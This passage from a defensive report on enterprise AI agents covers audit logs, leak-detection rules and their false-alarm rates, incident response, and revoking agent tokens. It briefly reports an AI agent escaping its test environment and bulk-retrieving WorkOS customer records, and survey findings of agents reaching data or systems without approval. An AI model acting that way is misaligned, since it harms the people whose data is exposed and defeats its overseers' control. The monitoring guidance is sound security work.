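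| Did anyone else receive the email? | No | Unknown, since a reply may omit a Bcc address |
| Did a policy check run? | Yes, and it allowed the email | Unknown |
| Did other sessions read the memo? | Two, and they sent nothing | Unknown |
| Who put the memo in the folder? | The warehouse planner | Unknown, because nobody knows which file to look up |

Microsoft warns that this kind of audit trail "looks present but is useless for forensics". The company could work out only which documents the assistant might have read. That would be 25 documents if the company can show that the task's limits were in force, and 5,000 otherwise.

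When a company can't tell whose data was exposed, it also has to warn more people. In November 2026, an attacker broke into the cloud service of Airbyte, which makes software for copying data between systems. Airbyte confirmed that the attacker had read stored credentials, or could not rule it out, for about 20% of its cloud customers, and it contacted all of them, according to Tricot (2026) in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*.

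### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A log that keeps the full text of every request, file and reply puts in one place the data that the other controls keep separate. At the invented company, it would contain passages from the salary list, customers' complaints, and employees' questions about sick leave. Attackers want such text. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how attackers stole prompts from three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to such companies, then made 125 endpoints ineligible for its zero-data-retention option.

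The six agencies recommend monitoring everything an agent does, including its internal reasoning and memory use. They acknowledge that the logs become very large and repetitive, and suggest storage-efficient methods. Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy among the unsolved research problems.

The invented company can reduce the risk by keeping different records for different periods:

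- It keeps identifiers, file versions, destinations and decisions for a year. These were enough for most of the reconstruction.
- It encrypts the text of requests and outgoing messages, deletes it after 30 days, and requires two people to agree before anyone opens it.
- It does not copy the text of files into the log, because the file store already has each version. During an investigation, it suspends deletion of the versions involved.

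The drawback is that if the company discovers a leak after 30 days, it may no longer have the wording of the request. The mail service may still have a copy of an email, but a web request leaves no such copy.

Storing a digest in place of the text saves space and lets an investigator confirm that a known document matches the digest. But a digest does not conceal a short secret, because anyone who obtains the digest of a six-digit code can compute the digests of all one million possible codes and find the match.

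The company must also keep the log out of the assistant's search index. Otherwise an employee who cannot open the salary list might find its contents in a record of someone else's question.

### How many companies can audit their agents

Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks inside a network, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets and published the results in October 2026. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

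The gap between 84% and 49% is more informative than either number, because the same people answered both questions. A company that believes it has good visibility should try to reconstruct one ordinary session before relying on that belief. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) also reports that 24% of respondents said AI had accessed data it should not have reached, and 26% said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval. Both figures may be too low, because a company without complete logs could miss such events. However, Illumio benefits if companies worry about agents, and no one independently checked what respondents said about their own organizations.

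SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports another survey, in which 46% of organizations could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days.

### Rules for detecting a leak

Detection software searches the log for sessions that somebody should examine. Three rules suit an agent that reads company data and sends messages.

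**Unusual reading volume.** The software compares the number of records an agent reads with the agent's normal level. This is useful for detecting bulk theft. In one incident, a security researcher's AI agent escaped its test environment and found an internal tool that held customer records at WorkOS, which sells login software. The agent first got in on 25 October 2026 and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS discovered this only after the bulk retrieval had ended, when an employee noticed unusually high use of a connected system, according to the company's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The tool had no request rate limit. A volume rule could have raised an alert during the bulk retrieval, but probably not on 25 October. It would also miss the leaked closure memo, because the assistant read only two files.

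The software raises an alert when an agent sends data to an address, site or code repository for the first time. This can catch data going to an attacker's mailbox, but it also flags the first message to every new customer and misses data leaked by email to an existing contact.

The software looks for sessions in which the agent **reads sensitive data and then sends something outside the company**. This pattern is the closest match to an actual leak, and checking for it can catch a leak that involves only one email. However, the check depends on labels, so it would have missed the unlabelled PDF.

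The six agencies also recommend looking for differences between an agent's stated plans and its actions, and comparing its reports with independent logs. For example, if the assistant reports sending one email but the mail service delivered two, an investigator should find out why.

### How many alerts are real

Real leaks are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the invented company's agents run 20,000 sessions a month, of which two leak data. A broad detector catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. A combined rule, which flags a session only if the agent both reads sensitive data and sends data to a new external destination, catches 75% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless sessions.

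| | Broad detector | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks detected per month | 2 × 90% = 1.8 | 2 × 75% = 1.5 |
| False alerts per month | 19,998 × 1% ≈ 200 | 19,998 × 0.05% ≈ 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 13% |
| Work at 20 minutes per alert | 67 hours | 4 hours |

The broad detector finds 0.3 more leaks a month than the combined rule, or between three and four more a year, but it takes 63 more hours of work every month. If the security team properly examines fewer than 83% of the broad detector's alerts (1.5 ÷ 1.8), it will catch fewer leaks than with the combined rule. People who see about 110 false alerts for each real one are unlikely to stay that thorough, since the testers who approved dangerous commands became less attentive after only 50 prompts.

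Alerting only when a session includes both a sensitive read and a new external destination reduces false alarms, because harmless sessions seldom include both. If 2% of harmless sessions include a sensitive read, 2.5% include a new external destination, and the two are independent, then 0.05% include both (0.02 × 0.025). In practice they may not be independent. Preparing a contract for a new customer, for example, always involves a sensitive document and a new address, so the company should measure the combined rate on its own logs.

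General-purpose monitoring can do much worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test that applied generic monitoring rules to recorded agent runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o in the AgentDojo benchmark, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. At those rates, the invented company would get about 5,860 false alerts and 1.4 real ones a month. Benchmark tasks differ from a company's normal work, but a company should still ask a vendor for the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

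False alarms also limit what a company can automate. The agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If every alert suspended the assistant, the broad detector would suspend it more than six times a day, and the combined rule about once every three days. Holding only the suspicious message until a person reviews it is much less disruptive and can prevent the leak.

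### Responding in the right order

Many companies respond slowly. In the survey reported by SecureWorld, only 32% could automatically detect and contain an agent's unauthorized action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual steps. About 4% first learned of trouble from a customer or partner, as happened with the closure memo. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response took 15 hours on average among 600 security chiefs surveyed by the security company Trellix.

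The invented company's plan starts with whatever limits the damage fastest:

1. **Stop outgoing traffic.** Block the agent at the network proxy and hold its queued emails, ticket replies and code pushes. This takes one setting per channel and leaves the evidence intact.
2. **Revoke tokens.** The proxy cannot stop a thief who uses a stolen token from another computer. Revoke access tokens, refresh tokens and any separate tokens that connectors obtained.
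3. **Suspend the agent.** Disable its identity so that it cannot obtain new tokens or start new tasks.
4. **Preserve logs.** Copy the records from every system before routine deletion removes them. Google Cloud also recommends collecting and backing up the logs of affected resources for forensic analysis.
5. **Establish what the agent read and sent.** Start from the shared identifier, then search for other sessions that involved the same file, destination or instruction.
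6. **Notify.** Tell the data's owner, the people affected and any regulator that the law requires. A legal deadline may arrive before the investigation ends, so the first notice can separate what the company has confirmed from what it cannot yet rule out.
7. **Correct the permission.** Remove the mistake that exposed the data, and test the correction before restarting the agent.

Airbyte's timeline shows that the early steps can take hours even when a whole team works on them. The attacker first accessed credentials at 6:20 p.m. on 16 November, and Airbyte declared a security incident at 10:36 p.m. The team then revoked keys and identities and shut down affected systems, finally shutting down the entire service at 4:45 a.m., more than ten hours after the first access. It finished its first round of calls and emails to customers by 1:01 p.m. and contacted more people on 19 November, when new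 evidence arrived.

On 25 November, the attacker used Airbyte's publishing access to release tampered versions of its software packages that could send users' credentials to an outside server. Airbyte stopped downloads 4 hours and 40 minutes after the first one appeared. The release suggests that the first round of revocation had missed a way to publish. A company should therefore list every credential that a compromised system could read, including those that seem unrelated to the leak.

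When a vendor's system is compromised, the company has to revoke credentials in the services those credentials give access to. Tricot tells Airbyte's customers to revoke each credential in the source or destination application before entering a new one in Airbyte. If a customer only replaced the credential in Airbyte, the attacker's copy might still work. After the Drift thefts, Google Threat Intelligence Group advised companies to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift and to investigate all connected systems.

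### Why a disabled agent may keep working

Disabling an agent usually stops it from getting new tokens but does not cancel those it already has. Okta, which sells identity management software, says its "kill switch" for agents has three manual steps. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues its tokens. Existing tokens work until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Nothing triggers the switch automatically, so Okta advises companies that need a fast response to set up alerts and written instructions for staff.

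Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* describes the same limitation. If the invented company's assistant received a one-hour token at 9:55 and an administrator deactivated its app registration at 10:00, the token would still work until 10:55. An agent sending an email every ten seconds could send 330 more emails before the token expired.

With continuous access evaluation, a Microsoft service can end access when an account is disabled, for example, without waiting for the token to expire. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that when an administrator marks an application as compromised, Microsoft's identity service revokes its access. This works only if the application's tokens carry a marker for the feature. Microsoft's own applications have the marker, but others may not. Without it, tokens normally last 60 to 90 minutes.

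Some applications also create their own sessions after a user or agent signs in. Microsoft therefore recommends making sure applications end those sessions and stop accepting Microsoft's tokens, even ones still valid.

An administrator who doesn't know which agent is responsible for a leak can block all of them. Microsoft has policies that stop every agent identity in an organization from obtaining tokens. But agents built with earlier versions of some Microsoft products may not have agent identities, so these policies might not block them. Blocking everything can also break Microsoft features that depend on agents, sometimes without a clear error. Microsoft advises running the policies in a report-only mode before enforcing them, and a company should do this well before an emergency.

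Deactivating the agent is better than deleting it, because Microsoft keeps a deleted application for only 30 days and investigators may need its configuration for longer. Deactivation preserves the configuration, but an application's owner can undo it, so an administrator should remove the other owners first.

Microsoft recommends that companies practise revoking access before they need to. The invented company could do this every three months with a test copy of its assistant. An administrator would save one of the copy's tokens, carry out the first three steps of the plan, and then use the saved token to request a harmless file from each service. If a service returns the file, the company needs another way to cut off access to that service.

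For the closure memo, the last step is to move the PDF out of the "Customer copies" folder, delete its text from the assistant's index, and check whether other internal files have ended up in customers' folders. The company then adds a release test that uses a dummy memo in a test customer's folder. The dummy memo will keep appearing in test emails until the software stops treating a file as safe to send just because of its folder.
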